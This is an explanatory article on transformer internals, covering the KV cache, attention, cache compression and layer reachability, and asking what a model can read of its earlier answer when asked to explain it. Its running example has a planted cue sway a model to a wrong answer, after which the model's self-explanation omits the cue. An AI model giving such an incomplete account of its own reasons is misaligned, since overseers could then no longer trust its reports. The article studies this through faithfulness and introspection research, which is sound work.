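# What a language model can read of its earlier answer when it explains that answer

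## What happens inside the model between an answer and the question why?

A large language model is a program that continues text. In a chat service, the model continues the user's message with a reply. If the user then asks why it gave a certain answer, the model writes a self-explanation, which is an account of the reasons for that answer. Unlike the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, a self-explanation begins when the answer is already in the conversation.

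People rely on self-explanations to debug a model and to judge whether its stated reasons are its real ones. Eftekharizadeh (2026) notes in *What Would Falsify It?* that these uses assume a causal link between the computation that produced the answer and the separate one that produces the explanation. The later computation might draw on what the earlier one left behind, or it might construct a plausible story from the answer alone. What it can draw on depends on the model's architecture.

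### From text to the next token

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the standard architecture, the transformer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token has a position in the sequence, and each position has its own column of computation, a stack of layers that the model works through from bottom to top. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, has 28 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

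Each column starts at the bottom with a vector (a list of numbers) that the model looks up for the token. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Its value after layer l is called the hidden state at that layer, written h^l. The looked-up vector is h^0, and the final state in a model with L layers is h^L. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

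Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention is the only place where columns touch. It uses three further vectors, the query, the key and the value, which the model gets by multiplying the hidden state by learned matrices. At layer l and position i:

- query: q(i) = W_Q h^(l−1)(i)
- key: k(i) = W_K h^(l−1)(i)
- value: v(i) = W_V h^(l−1)(i)

The model compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. The score is q(i)·k(j)/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then adds up the values v(j), each multiplied by its weight, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The key determines how well an earlier position matches the query, and the value is the content copied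 from it. This computation is one attention head, and a layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. For a word like "bank", a head can copy information from "water" and "mud" earlier in the text, and later layers can then treat the word as a riverbank.

A causal mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero, so information moves between positions only from earlier tokens to later ones.

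The feed-forward block works inside a single column. It combines what attention has brought in and adds associated facts from the model's weights. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, once "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" are together in one column, the block can add that the bridge is in San Francisco.

At the top of the column, an output matrix turns h^L into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In a step called sampling, ordinary code outside the network then picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and enters the bottom of the next column, where the computation repeats.

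### Two ways to run the same model

The model writes one token at a time because no column can start before its token exists. When the text is already there, as with a user's message, the model can run all the columns in parallel. Layer 1 needs only the h^0 vectors, so the model can compute layer 1 for every column at once, then layer 2, and so on. This parallel pass is called the prefill. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains that designers accept the architecture's restrictions because this parallelism makes training on long texts practical.

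Each new column needs the keys and values of all earlier columns at every layer. The program saves these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. One can picture the cache as one block of memory per layer, with a cell for each position. Prefill fills the cells for the given text, and each generated token adds a cell to every block.

Between two chat messages, a service may keep the cache from the earlier turn, which *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) calls prefix caching. Or it may discard the cache and run the whole transcript through prefill again when the next message arrives. The model ends up with the same keys and values either way, apart from tiny rounding differences. This is because, as Zhang (2026) argues in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, the entry for position i depends only on tokens 1 to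 i under the causal mask, so later tokens cannot change it.

### A planet question, token by token

Suppose a user sends a 32-layer model this prompt: "An expert who looked at this question favours (B). Which planet has the shortest day? (A) Jupiter (B) Saturn (C) Earth (D) Mars". The right answer is Jupiter, but the model replies "(B)". Without the sentence about the expert, the same model picks (A), so that sentence is a known cause of the answer. When the user asks, "Why did you choose (B)?", the model begins, "Because Saturn spins very fast". Saturn does spin very fast, but this explanation leaves out the expert's opinion.

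The set-up follows Eftekharizadeh, who puts a sentence naming a wrong option before each question and asks the model in a later turn to explain its answer. This is useful because the experimenter knows something that a truthful explanation should include.

Chat software also inserts markers where a turn begins or ends. The conversation runs as follows, with invented but realistic position numbers and each marker counted as one token.

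| Position | Token | What the model picks at the top of this column |
|---|---|---|
| 1–79 | the user's message, with its markers | nothing, since the next token is already there |
| 80 | marker that opens the model's turn | "(" |
| 81 | "(" | "B" |
| 82 | "B" | ")" |
| 83 | ")" | marker that ends the turn |
| 84 | marker that ends the turn | nothing |
| 85–94 | "Why did you choose (B)?", with its markers | nothing |
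| 95 | marker that opens the model's turn | "Because" |

The model prefills positions 1 to 80 in one pass and picks "(" from the top of column 80. It then runs columns 81, 82 and 83 one after another. When the reply is complete, the cache holds keys and values for 83 positions at 32 layers, or 2,656 cells. The user's second message starts another prefill, which processes columns 84 to 95 together. At each layer, column 95 can use the keys and values of all 94 columns before it. The model then picks "Because" from the top of column 95.

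The model produces the letter B from column 81, the column of the opening bracket. It computes column 82, which belongs to the token "B", only after choosing the letter, so column 82 cannot have influenced that choice. The model uses column 82 to predict the closing bracket. *HybridGen* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, describes the same order in general terms: the model first produces a token, then takes it as its next input, and only then computes keys and values for it.

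The gap is even clearer with random sampling. Column 81 might give B a probability of 60 per cent and A 40 per cent. A random number generator outside the network then determines which one is output, and the model first receives the result in column 82.

Column 82 can read columns 1 to 81 through attention, so its vectors may well contain traces of what led to the letter, but those traces are copies made afterwards. Examining the decision itself requires looking at position 81 or earlier. Eftekharizadeh therefore edits the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, end their prompts with "Answer: (", so that the letter has to be the next token.

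The letter is decided at position 81, but the preference behind it may form earlier, since column 80 can already draw on the whole question. Wong and colleagues argue that the model selects one of the listed options soon after reading the list and attaches the matching letter only near the point of output. If so, the preference for Saturn could exist around position 79, and column 81 would mostly convert it into "B". In either case, the computation behind the answer lies in columns 1 to 81.

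### The two links from answer to explanation

In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) distinguish two routes by which information passes from one position to a later one. In token feedback, the top of column 81 produces probabilities, "B" is sampled from them, and "B" becomes the input at the bottom of column 82. Through attention, each layer in a later column reads keys and values stored in earlier columns, but only those from the same layer.

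Both routes use attention. Column 95's only direct input is the marker token at its bottom, so it gets everything else about the conversation through attention. Even the letter "B" has to come from column 82 or from the user's question, which repeats the letter. The routes differ in whether the information passed through the written "B". Information that didn't pass through it comes from columns 1 to 81, either directly or through columns in between that have copied it.

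In that sense the stored keys and values are the only channel apart from the text. Column 95 otherwise has only its own token and the model's weights, which are the same in every conversation. Anything about the choice of B that was never written down but still influences the explanation must therefore have come through this cache, which keeps much but not all of the computation behind that choice.

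For a fixed model, the cache is a deterministic function of the text, so it contains no information beyond what the model could regenerate from the transcript. Zhang makes this point in another context. The cache still matters because it holds results that the model has already computed, and column 95, with 32 layers of its own, may be unable to recompute them all. A researcher can also test the cache's effect separately from the text's by altering a stored vector while leaving every word of the transcript unchanged.

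The same fact applies to forced answers, which an experimenter writes into the model's turn in place of sampled ones. If the experimenter writes "(B)", the cache is identical to the one that sampling "(B)" would have produced, so no cell records who chose the letter. The only clue is how well the letter fits the states in the columns before it, which might have favored A.

### Telling the links apart

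The wording of an explanation reveals little about which link the model used. If the model had written "Because an expert favoured it", it could have taken that from the user's message, which column 95 can read like any other text, without using anything from the decision at position 81. An explanation that doesn't mention the expert is just as hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh points out that the computation behind the explanation may never have used the cue, or may have used it without naming it.

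Researchers therefore look inside the model, where the evidence can support three different claims, each of which can be true without the next. Information about the expert's influence may be stored at position 81, the model may be able to read that information at a later token, and the explanation may depend on it.

The logit lens estimates what a hidden state stores. It passes a state from a middle layer through the model's output matrix, as if it were the final state, and shows which tokens that state favours. Lincroft and colleagues warn that the result only approximates what the state contains, and that the model may not use the information the lens shows.

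Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular internal vector. The researcher replaces that vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run, such as the state at position 81 from a run in which the expert favoured (C), and measures how the output changes.

In concept injection, a researcher adds a vector that represents a known concept to chosen hidden states, and so knows in advance what an accurate report would mention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses this method to test whether models can report on their own states. One of its criteria matches the division between the two links, because it requires the state to influence the report internally and not through the model's sampled outputs. A report does not meet this criterion if the model identifies the concept only by rereading its own sentences.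 In a similar test for the planet question, a researcher could force the answer "(B)", add a vector for an unrelated concept at position 81, leave the transcript unchanged, and check whether the model mentions the concept when it explains its answer.

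## What does the cache keep that the written answer does not show?

The written answer to the planet question is three tokens: "(", "B" and ")". By the time the user asks why, the cache holds tens of thousands of numbers for each token. These numbers come from the middle of the computation, so they may contain information that the text leaves out, such as the expert's influence on the choice. But the program keeps only what later columns need to continue the text, so it discards much of what the model computed in column 81.

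### From hidden state to key and value

In its simplest form, a key or a value is a hidden state multiplied by a matrix. Most current models add two steps, which Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out. The model normalises the hidden state first, and it rotates each key according to its position. For layer l and position i, where h^(l−1)(i) is the output of layer l−1:

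- normalised state: n(i) = RMSNorm(h^(l−1)(i))
- key: k(i) = R(i) W_K n(i)
- value: v(i) = W_V n(i)

RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The division removes the vector's length, so h and 2h produce the same key and value. The matrix R(i) rotates pairs of entries in the key by angles that depend on i, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between two tokens. The rotation is reversible, so it loses no information.

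Each layer has its own W_K and W_V, which usually make the vector shorter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, like the model in the planet example. A copy of its configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At each layer, a token's key and value therefore have 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers each. Over 32 layers, the cache stores 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 128 KiB per token, or about 12 megabytes for the 94 earlier tokens available to column 95. The layer inputs, h^0 to h^31, contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token, twice as many as the keys and values.

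### What the model computes and does not store

Column 95 compares its own query with the stored keys and adds up the stored values. It makes no other use of column 81, so the program throws away everything else that column 81 produced. For Llama-3.1-8B the balance looks like this:

| Quantity at position 81 | How many numbers | In the cache afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| keys | 32,768 | yes |
| values | 32,768 | yes |
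| layer inputs, h^0 to h^31 | 131,072 | only as keys and values |
| queries | 131,072 | no |
| attention weights | 82,944 | no |
| feed-forward activations | 458,752 | no |
| output of the top layer, h^32 | 4,096 | no |
| probabilities for the next token | about 128,000 | no |
| random number for sampling | 1 | no |

A query is used only in its own column. Once column 81 has compared its query with the keys of positions 1 to 81, no later column uses that query. Engineers would sometimes find past queries useful. *KARA* (2026), a method for shrinking the cache of reasoning models, uses recent queries to rate the stored cells, and it has to run the recent tokens through the model again to get them.

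The attention weights measure how strongly column 81 drew on each earlier token, including the tokens of the sentence about the expert. They would be useful for explaining the answer, but column 95 cannot read them, or recompute them from the stored keys without column 81's query. Storing them would take a lot of memory, because their number grows with the square of the text's length. *SelKV* (2026), another compression method, therefore builds the cache without them and recomputes them only for the last few tokens. The cache does keep the result of column 81's attention, because whatever column 81 copied from the expert's sentence goes into the hidden state, and from there into the keys and values of the layers above.

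The feed-forward activations disappear in a similar way. At each layer, the feed-forward block expands the vector to 14,336 entries, shrinks it back to 4,096, and adds the result to the residual stream. Only this sum can affect later computation.

The cache does not store the top layer's output. The keys and values of layer 32 come from h^31, and there is no layer 33 to make keys and values from h^32. The program uses h^32 once, to score the vocabulary, so whatever layer 32 added in column 81 can influence later text only through the sampled token. The same is true of the probabilities and the random number.

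### Do values pass on the whole hidden state?

Some people who believe that models can introspect argue that a cached value passes on the hidden state with little loss, so a later column could in principle access nearly everything an earlier one had computed.

A value can preserve every direction in the hidden state only if it has at least as many entries. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of six small models that Qasim and colleagues examined, both have 1,024 entries, so W_V could preserve every direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a value has 128 entries for a hidden state of 896. Llama-3.1-8B lies in between, with 1,024 for 4,096. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024 must send at least 3,072 independent directions to zero, and two normalised states that differ only along those directions have the same value. The key can preserve up to 1,024 further directions, but a later column uses keys only to set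 its attention weights.

The values are narrow because the model uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head to save memory. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) states that, for n tokens, h query heads, g key-value heads and a head size of d, this shrinks the cache at one layer from 2nhd numbers to 2ngd. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key-value head, so the cache shrinks to a quarter of the size.

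The residual stream makes up for some of this loss, because each later layer projects whatever is still in the stream again with different matrices. Two neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B together store 4,096 numbers per token, as many as the hidden state has. A preference for Saturn that forms at layer 12 and persists can affect what twenty layers store, from 13 to 32, while something that layer 12 adds and layer 13 removes can affect only what layer 13 stores. The cache has half as many numbers as the 32 layer inputs, but it may keep more than half of their information because those inputs largely repeat one another.

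A component's size is also a poor guide to whether losing it matters, because even a small one can evidently decide what the model writes next. Qasim and colleagues reduced the key and value matrices of two small models to half their rank. The reduced matrices kept more than 95 per cent of the original strength, measured by squared singular values, but the models then reproduced only 5 to 15 per cent of the tokens they had written before.

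More information is lost when a later position reads the cache. An attention head at position 95 receives a weighted average of the values at all the positions it can attend to, and that average has only 128 numbers. If the head gives position 81 a weight of 0.3, the other 0.7 of the weight goes to other positions. The strong claim is therefore plausible for features that persist through many layers, but wrong as a general statement about values.

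### Models that store less

All of this assumes that the cache has a cell for every position at every layer. In long conversations that takes a lot of memory, and many recent models no longer store all of these cells.

A sliding window limits how far back a layer can attend. In Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, and the other 10 attend to the whole text. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (Xiaomi MiMo Team, 2026) explains that the program can delete cells once they fall out of the window, which cuts the cache of a long text to about a seventh. The planet conversation fits inside the window. But if the answer were several paragraphs long, the cells for its opening words would be gone from the 60 layers by the time the user asked why. The 10 full layers would still have their own cells for those words, but what the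 deleted cells held could reach the explanation only if columns in between had copied it.

The damage may be smaller than the number of layers suggests. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) notes that even in models with full attention in every layer, many attention heads come to focus on nearby text, and only a few carry information over long distances.

Linear attention does not keep a separate cell for each position. In its basic form, a layer keeps one matrix S and adds the product of each new token's value and key to it: S(i) = S(i−1) + v(i)k(i)ᵀ. A later column multiplies S by its query. The matrix stays the same size however long the text gets, so all the tokens share the space, and a researcher who wanted to replace only column 81's contribution afterward could not do it by replacing a cell.

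*ZGCM-1* (2026) compares the two designs at 256K tokens, using models of about 7.4 billion parameters. With standard attention in all 32 layers, the cache takes 32 GiB, or 128 KiB per token. A model with linear attention in 21 of its 28 layers needs 7 GiB. The ZGCM-1 model, which has 128-token windows in 27 of its 32 layers, needs 5 GiB.

Latent compression keeps a cell for each token but makes it smaller. The model stores one short vector per token and layer, and expands it into the keys and values of all heads when a later column uses them. DeepSeek introduced the method in its V2 model. According to Qasim and colleagues, it cut that model's cache by 93.3 per cent.

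The company's newer models also merge tokens. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek-V4 model with 43 layers compresses the entries along the text, fourfold in 21 layers and 128-fold in 20. At 128-fold, one entry stands for more tokens than the whole planet conversation has. Every layer also keeps ordinary entries for a short window of recent tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs at one million tokens.

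The most extreme case so far is the successor to the smaller V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token, about 1/147 of what Llama-3.1-8B stores. The model has 40 layers, and layers 21 to 40 take their long-range keys and values from h^20 instead of from their own inputs. If this model answered the planet question, nothing column 81 computed above layer 20 would enter the long-range cache. Those results would remain only in the window entries, which each layer still makes from its own state, and only while the answer was recent.

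Eviction, by contrast, is an option in the serving program and works with models of many designs. The program deletes cells that seem unimportant. SelKV starts from a target share of cells to keep. It always keeps the last 16 tokens, fills the remaining places with the cells that score highest on recent attention, and merges or drops the others. A cell that helps the model continue its current sentence may score well while the cell at position 81 scores badly, in which case the cell at position 81 could already be merged or dropped by the time someone asks about the answer.

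Qasim and colleagues tested five eviction methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. With 384 of 512 tokens still in the cache, the models wrote the same tokens as with a full cache only 6 to 28 per cent of the time. Token match is a strict measure because one different word changes everything after it, and the test used only five passages. But the token probabilities also changed a lot, so the models had been using the deleted cells.

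### Rereading rebuilds the cache

A model can rebuild a discarded standard cache because, as Zhang argues, later tokens never change earlier entries. In *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, Pakniyat (2026) proves this by tracing the effect of adding a token to a text of n tokens.

When a new token is added, the looked-up vectors of the first n positions stay the same. Normalisation, the matrices and the feed-forward block each work on one position at a time, so the new token cannot affect earlier positions there. Attention mixes positions, but the causal mask gives the new token a weight of exactly zero in every earlier column. So if the first n hidden states are unchanged after one layer, they are unchanged after the next, and so on to the top. Pakniyat also shows that the new column can be computed from its own token and the cache alone,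 with the same output as a full reread.

The argument also applies to the quantities that the program discarded. A researcher with the tokens and the weights can rerun column 81 from outside the model and recover its queries, attention weights and probabilities. Only the random number cannot be recovered. Column 95, however, has access only to the cached keys and values.

Qasim and colleagues had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with the cache and then again without it, by rereading the whole text at every step. The models always chose the most probable token, and each model wrote the same 30 tokens both times. But the reread has to use the same attention pattern as the original run. Qasim and colleagues also recomputed keys and values for Gemma 3-4B, which has sliding windows in 29 of its 34 layers, by a method that ignored the windows. The model's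 score on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2 to 25 per cent, close to chance.

They also propose replacing the cache with one stored hidden state per token, which would take 5 KB instead of 136 KB for Gemma 3-4B. They estimate only the computation needed to get from a hidden state to its key and value. But a key at layer 20 requires h^19, so a single vector from an earlier layer is enough only if the program also reruns the layers in between.

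The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 16-bit formats that most models run in, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a cached run adds numbers in a different order from a full reread. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two on school mathematics problems with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. All 31,500 pairs of runs produced different texts in 16-bit arithmetic, while no token changed in 600 examples per model in 32-bit arithmetic.

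The 32-bit result is what the proof predicts. It is harder to tell from this paper how often rounding changes a text in practice, because its figures are inconsistent. The paper measures the gap between the two runs by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average is above 10 in the main experiment, which means the predictions are almost unrelated, but only about 0.11 in the comparison with 32-bit arithmetic, where the 16-bit runs differed in about 1 per cent of tokens. The large figure may come partly from comparing runs whose texts had already diverged. The small one is closer to what one would expect from rounding.

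Rounding usually changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, so it should not overturn a lead of 60 to 40 for B over A. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which compares different number formats, finds that for some prompts the difference arises only in the last step, the multiplication by the output matrix. The hidden states before that step are then practically the same, and so is the cache. Developers can also remove the differences with software that always adds numbers in the same order, and DeepSeek-V4 comes with such software.

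Some services allow a larger error. When a user returns to a stored conversation with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the service may have deleted the window entries. To rebuild them exactly, the model would have to reprocess the last 40 windows' worth of tokens, one window for each layer. Instead, it reprocesses only one window's worth, an approximation that DeepSeek says has a negligible effect on performance. When the user then asks why the model gave its answer, the states in the cache may differ by more than rounding from the states that produced the answer. Nobody has reported whether this affects explanations.

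In most conversations, little of the cache has to be recomputed. Xiaomi's MiMo Team report that when people use their service through the main agent programs, it finds an average of 93 per cent of the cache it needs already in storage and recomputes the rest.

### What the cache reveals about a choice

A forced "(B)" leaves the same cache as a sampled one only if the same model processes both. If a second model reads the transcript and explains why the first one chose Saturn, it builds its own cache, with different contents and often a different size. For example, Qwen3-0.6B stores 112 KB per token and Qwen2.5-1.5B stores 28 KB, although both have 28 layers. The second model may guess the reason correctly, but no internal state of the first model contributes to the guess. The same is true when a company replaces a model with a newer version after the answer but before the user asks for an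 explanation.

Changes to the transcript have a similar effect. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026), changing one field in a prompt left every key and value before the field unchanged (a measured difference of 0.0) but made the entries after it invalid. If chat software shortened the user's first message before sending the conversation back to the model, the model would explain its answer from states computed from the shortened conversation. If the software cut the sentence about the expert, column 81 would probably favour (A) when the model reread the conversation, even though the answer in the transcript would still be "(B)".

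This suggests that the cache, unlike the written letter, can show how likely the letter was. The keys and values at position 81 come from the states that led to the probabilities. If the model gave B a probability of 60 per cent and A 40 per cent, those states differ from the ones it would have had if certain. A model could in principle use that difference to report that it had been uncertain, or that it had given the written letter the lower probability.

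The model could not report which random number was drawn when its answer was sampled. If the sampling code picks "B" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.6, the cache is the same whether the number was 0.05 or 0.59. If the number had been 0.7, the model would have written "A". The cache would still be identical at position 81, and would differ from position 82 onwards only because the token is different.

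The probability also depends on the temperature, a setting outside the network. The sampling code divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. Scores that give B 60 per cent and A 40 per cent at a temperature of 1 give about 69 and 31 at 0.5, and B's probability approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches 0. The cache does not record this setting, so even if the model correctly detected a slight preference for B, that would not show whether B had been nearly a toss-up or almost certain.

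### Why it matters that the work is already done

The cache adds no information to the text, but because of it, column 95 doesn't have to recompute everything within its own 32 layers. This is true even when the model rereads the conversation, because it runs column 81 again and restores the same intermediate results before column 95 uses them.

The planet question and the model's weights together determine how strongly the expert's opinion moved the model towards B, but no sentence in the conversation states it. A stored record of it would still be useful, just as having the product of a multiplication problem is more useful than having only the problem.

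Li shows in a small experiment that models rely on such intermediate results. The prompt contains a rule, "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and elsewhere a field with the order's status. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" changes the right decision from cancelling to refusing. Li replaced the keys and values of the status field with those for the new status and left all later cells unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B still decided by the old status, scoring −0.028 on a scale where 0 means the old decision and 1 the new one. When Li also recomputed all the cells after the field, the score was 1.0.

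The later cells therefore held a conclusion that the model had drawn from the old status while reading, although the words at those positions didn't mention it. The model used this conclusion instead of the field itself, so someone reading only the text couldn't have told which status it was acting on. In this experiment, however, the model had not yet made its decision. To explain a finished answer, a model would have to find the relevant cells again and put their contents into words, which it doesn't have to do when continuing a task.

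## At which layers can a later token read an earlier one?

To put the contents of a stored cell into words, a later column has to read the cell and then process what it read. How much processing it can do depends on the layer at which it reads. The architecture lets a later position read an earlier position's vector h^l only at layer l+1. In the 32-layer model of the planet example, column 95 can read column 81's h^24 only in layer 25.

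### Where the rule comes from

The rule follows from the definition of attention. Let α(i, j) be the weight that position i gives to position j. Leaving out normalisation and the division into heads, layer l+1 computes the following at position i:

- attention: a(i) = W_O Σ α(i, j) W_V h^l(j), summed over all positions j up to i
- sum: u(i) = h^l(i) + a(i)
- output: h^(l+1)(i) = u(i) + FF(u(i)), where FF is the feed-forward block

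The weights α(i, j) come from queries and keys, which the model also computes from h^l. Layer l+1 therefore uses only the outputs of layer l at position i and earlier positions. No other layer takes h^l as its input.

Applying the formulas repeatedly shows that the state h^25 at position 95 depends on h^24 at positions 1 to 95, each of those states depends on h^23, and so on down to h^0. It never depends on h^25 or any higher state at another position. In general, on a grid with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top, a hidden state can affect only states in higher rows, in its own column or in columns to its right.

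A later column can read a given vector in only one layer, but it can read the vector's contents in higher layers too if they stay in the residual stream. For example, if a preference for Saturn first appears after layer 24 and stays in the residual stream, column 95 can read it in any layer from 25 to 32, but not in layer 24 or below.

Even at the same layer, one column cannot use what another has just computed. Suppose layer 12 in column 81 computes that the question is about astronomy. Layer 12 in column 82 cannot read that result, so column 82 must either compute it separately or read it at layer 13.

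DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a partial exception. It makes the long-range keys and values of layers 21 to 40 from h^20, so those twenty layers can all read the same vector. The general limit still holds because they are all above the layer that produced it.

### One write and one read per layer

*information flow in transformers* describes the same restriction from a programmer's point of view. It treats the model as a function that runs once for each token, and the cache as its memory, with one block per layer. The function can use a block only through a single instruction, which writes to the cell for the current position and then reads the cells for all positions up to that one. It must call this instruction exactly once for each block, taking the blocks in order.

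The write comes before the read, so each cell in the first block depends only on its own word. For the text "Fido is a", the function computes each of the block's three cells without using the other two words. In the planet conversation, the layer 1 value at position 81 represents only an opening bracket and is identical to the layer 1 value of any other "(" token, so it gives column 95 no information about Saturn or the expert.

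Later blocks hold the results of more computation, but the function also reaches them later. nostalgebraist compares a block that the function uses 20 per cent of the way through its run with one that it uses at 80 per cent. The later block would usually be the better one to read, because it can hold results that are too complex to compute in the first fifth of the run. But the function then has only a fifth of its run left to process what it reads, compared with four fifths for the earlier block.

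This seems wasteful during generation, because when column 95 starts, all 32 blocks already have entries for positions 1 to 94, yet column 95 must compute 24 layers before it can read the block for layer 25.

nostalgebraist attributes this restriction to training, where the program runs all the columns of a text in parallel, as in a prefill. If layer 1 could read the last block of the previous column, the program would have to finish each column before starting the next. A 32-layer model would then need 32,000 successive steps to process a training text of 1,000 tokens, instead of 32. Generation has to follow the same restriction because training can only teach the model to generate text if both do the same computation.

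### How many layers are left

Suppose the expert's influence on the choice first appears in h^24 at position 81. Column 95 can read it in layer 25, where the feed-forward block can then process it, and seven full layers remain after that, 26 to 32. If the influence is present after layer 10, column 95 can read it in layer 11 and has 21 full layers left.

The remaining depth is the number of full layers a later column still has after it reads a piece of information. In a model with L layers, it is at most L − l − 1 for information that first appears after layer l. For h^31 it is zero, because column 95 reads h^31 in layer 32, the last layer, and only that layer's feed-forward block can still act on it. No layer reads h^32 because it is the last layer's output.

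The remaining depth may be smaller than this maximum because column 95 also needs a suitable query. It can form a query for the reasons behind the letter only after it has collected the question "Why did you choose (B)?" from earlier columns. If this takes until layer 15, column 95 can first read a preference in layer 16, even if that preference has been there since layer 10. That leaves 16 full layers instead of 21. The delay makes no difference for information that appears after layer 24. If column 95 is ready after layer q, the remaining depth is at most L − max(l, q) − 1.

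Passing information through the 13 columns between 81 and 95 cannot make up for lost depth. Column 88 can read column 81's h^24 in layer 25, but the result is first available in column 88's h^25. Column 95 can read that in layer 26, which leaves six full layers. If the information also stops at column 92, five are left. Each stop uses up a layer because a column has to finish a layer before another column can read the result. Every route from column 81's h^24 to the top of column 95 goes through the same eight layers, and the stops change only which columns do the computation.

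Several intermediate columns can still work in parallel on different parts of what column 81 computed, and column 95 can then gather the results. This gives the model more computation, but no more sequential steps. A longer gap between columns doesn't add steps either. Column 500 reads column 81's h^24 in layer 25 and has seven full layers left, just as column 82 did.

This may make it easier for a model to work out a plausible reason for its answer than to report the real one, even when the real one is in its cache. The columns of the user's question can read the sentence about the expert from the lower layers upwards, and the model might infer there that such a sentence tends to sway an answer. This reconstruction needs nothing from the decision at position 81, and most of the model's 32 layers are available for it. If a trace of the actual decision appears only after layer 24, only seven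 layers are left to use it.

### Many routes up, none down

People who think models can introspect often point to the number of routes that information can take. The writer janus made this argument in a 2025 X post, *How information flows through transformers*. For an experiment in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel put a short summary of it in the model's prompt.

According to the summary, a transformer has two information highways. The residual stream runs up through the layers at each position, and the stream of keys and values runs across the positions at each layer. Information can combine steps up and steps across in any order. Between two points that are n layers and m positions apart, the number of paths is therefore the number of ways to choose which n of the m+n steps go up:

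C(m+n, n) = (m+n)! / (m! n!)

Information that moves up one layer and across two positions can take C(3, 1) = 3 paths. It can go up in its own column and then across. It can go across to the middle column, up there, and then across to the last column. Or it can go straight across and then up in the last column.

The number of paths grows very quickly. A 32-layer model has more than 10^80 paths from bottom to top across about 4,000 tokens, which exceeds a common estimate of the number of atoms in the visible universe.

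These paths begin and end in the stream of keys and values. The count from one hidden state to another is a little lower. Each of the n layers moves the information forward by zero or more positions, and the moves must add up to m, which gives C(m+n−1, n−1) paths. For the 14 positions from column 81 to column 95, the numbers are as follows:

| Information at position 81 first present in | Earliest layer where column 95 can read it | Full layers left | Paths to the top of column 95 |
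|---|---|---|---|
| h^0 | 1 | 31 | about 167 billion |
| h^10 | 11 | 21 | about 2.3 billion |
| h^24 | 25 | 7 | 116,280 |
| h^31 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| h^32 | none | none | 0 |

No path goes from a higher layer to a lower one, so none of the 116,280 paths from h^24 passes through layer 20 of column 95. Adding more tokens in between would create more paths, but none of those would pass through it either.

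The count is good evidence that a later token can access earlier states, but much weaker evidence of how much information reaches it. All 167 billion paths in the first row end in one hidden state, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. The count also includes paths to which the model gives almost no weight. If information crosses between columns five times, with an attention weight of 0.3 each time, the weights multiply to about 0.002. janus suggests that so many overlapping paths probably help a model reconstruct its earlier states faithfully. That may be true, but it depends on what the trained weights do along those paths, which can't be determined from the count.

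### Back to the bottom through a written token

The one way down runs through the text. Tirosh and colleagues write the two channels between positions in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Here p(i) stands for the probabilities at the top of column i, and x(i+1) for the token that the sampling code picks from them:

- attention: h^l(i) → h^(l+1)(j), for any position j from i onwards
- token feedback: h^L(i) → p(i) → x(i+1) → h^0(i+1)

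Attention always passes information one layer up. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the single token the model generates at each step, which is fed back in as input. A choice among V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. For comparison, the keys and values that Llama-3.1-8B stores for one token take up about a million bits.

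A token usually carries far less than 17 bits, because most of the vocabulary has almost no chance of being chosen. At position 81 only A and B had a real chance, so the letter can pass on at most about one bit. It shows that B was chosen, but not by how much B was favored over A. The cache may hold signs of how strongly A was considered, but if the balance between the two letters settled after layer 28, column 82 reads it in layer 29 and has only three full layers left to use it.

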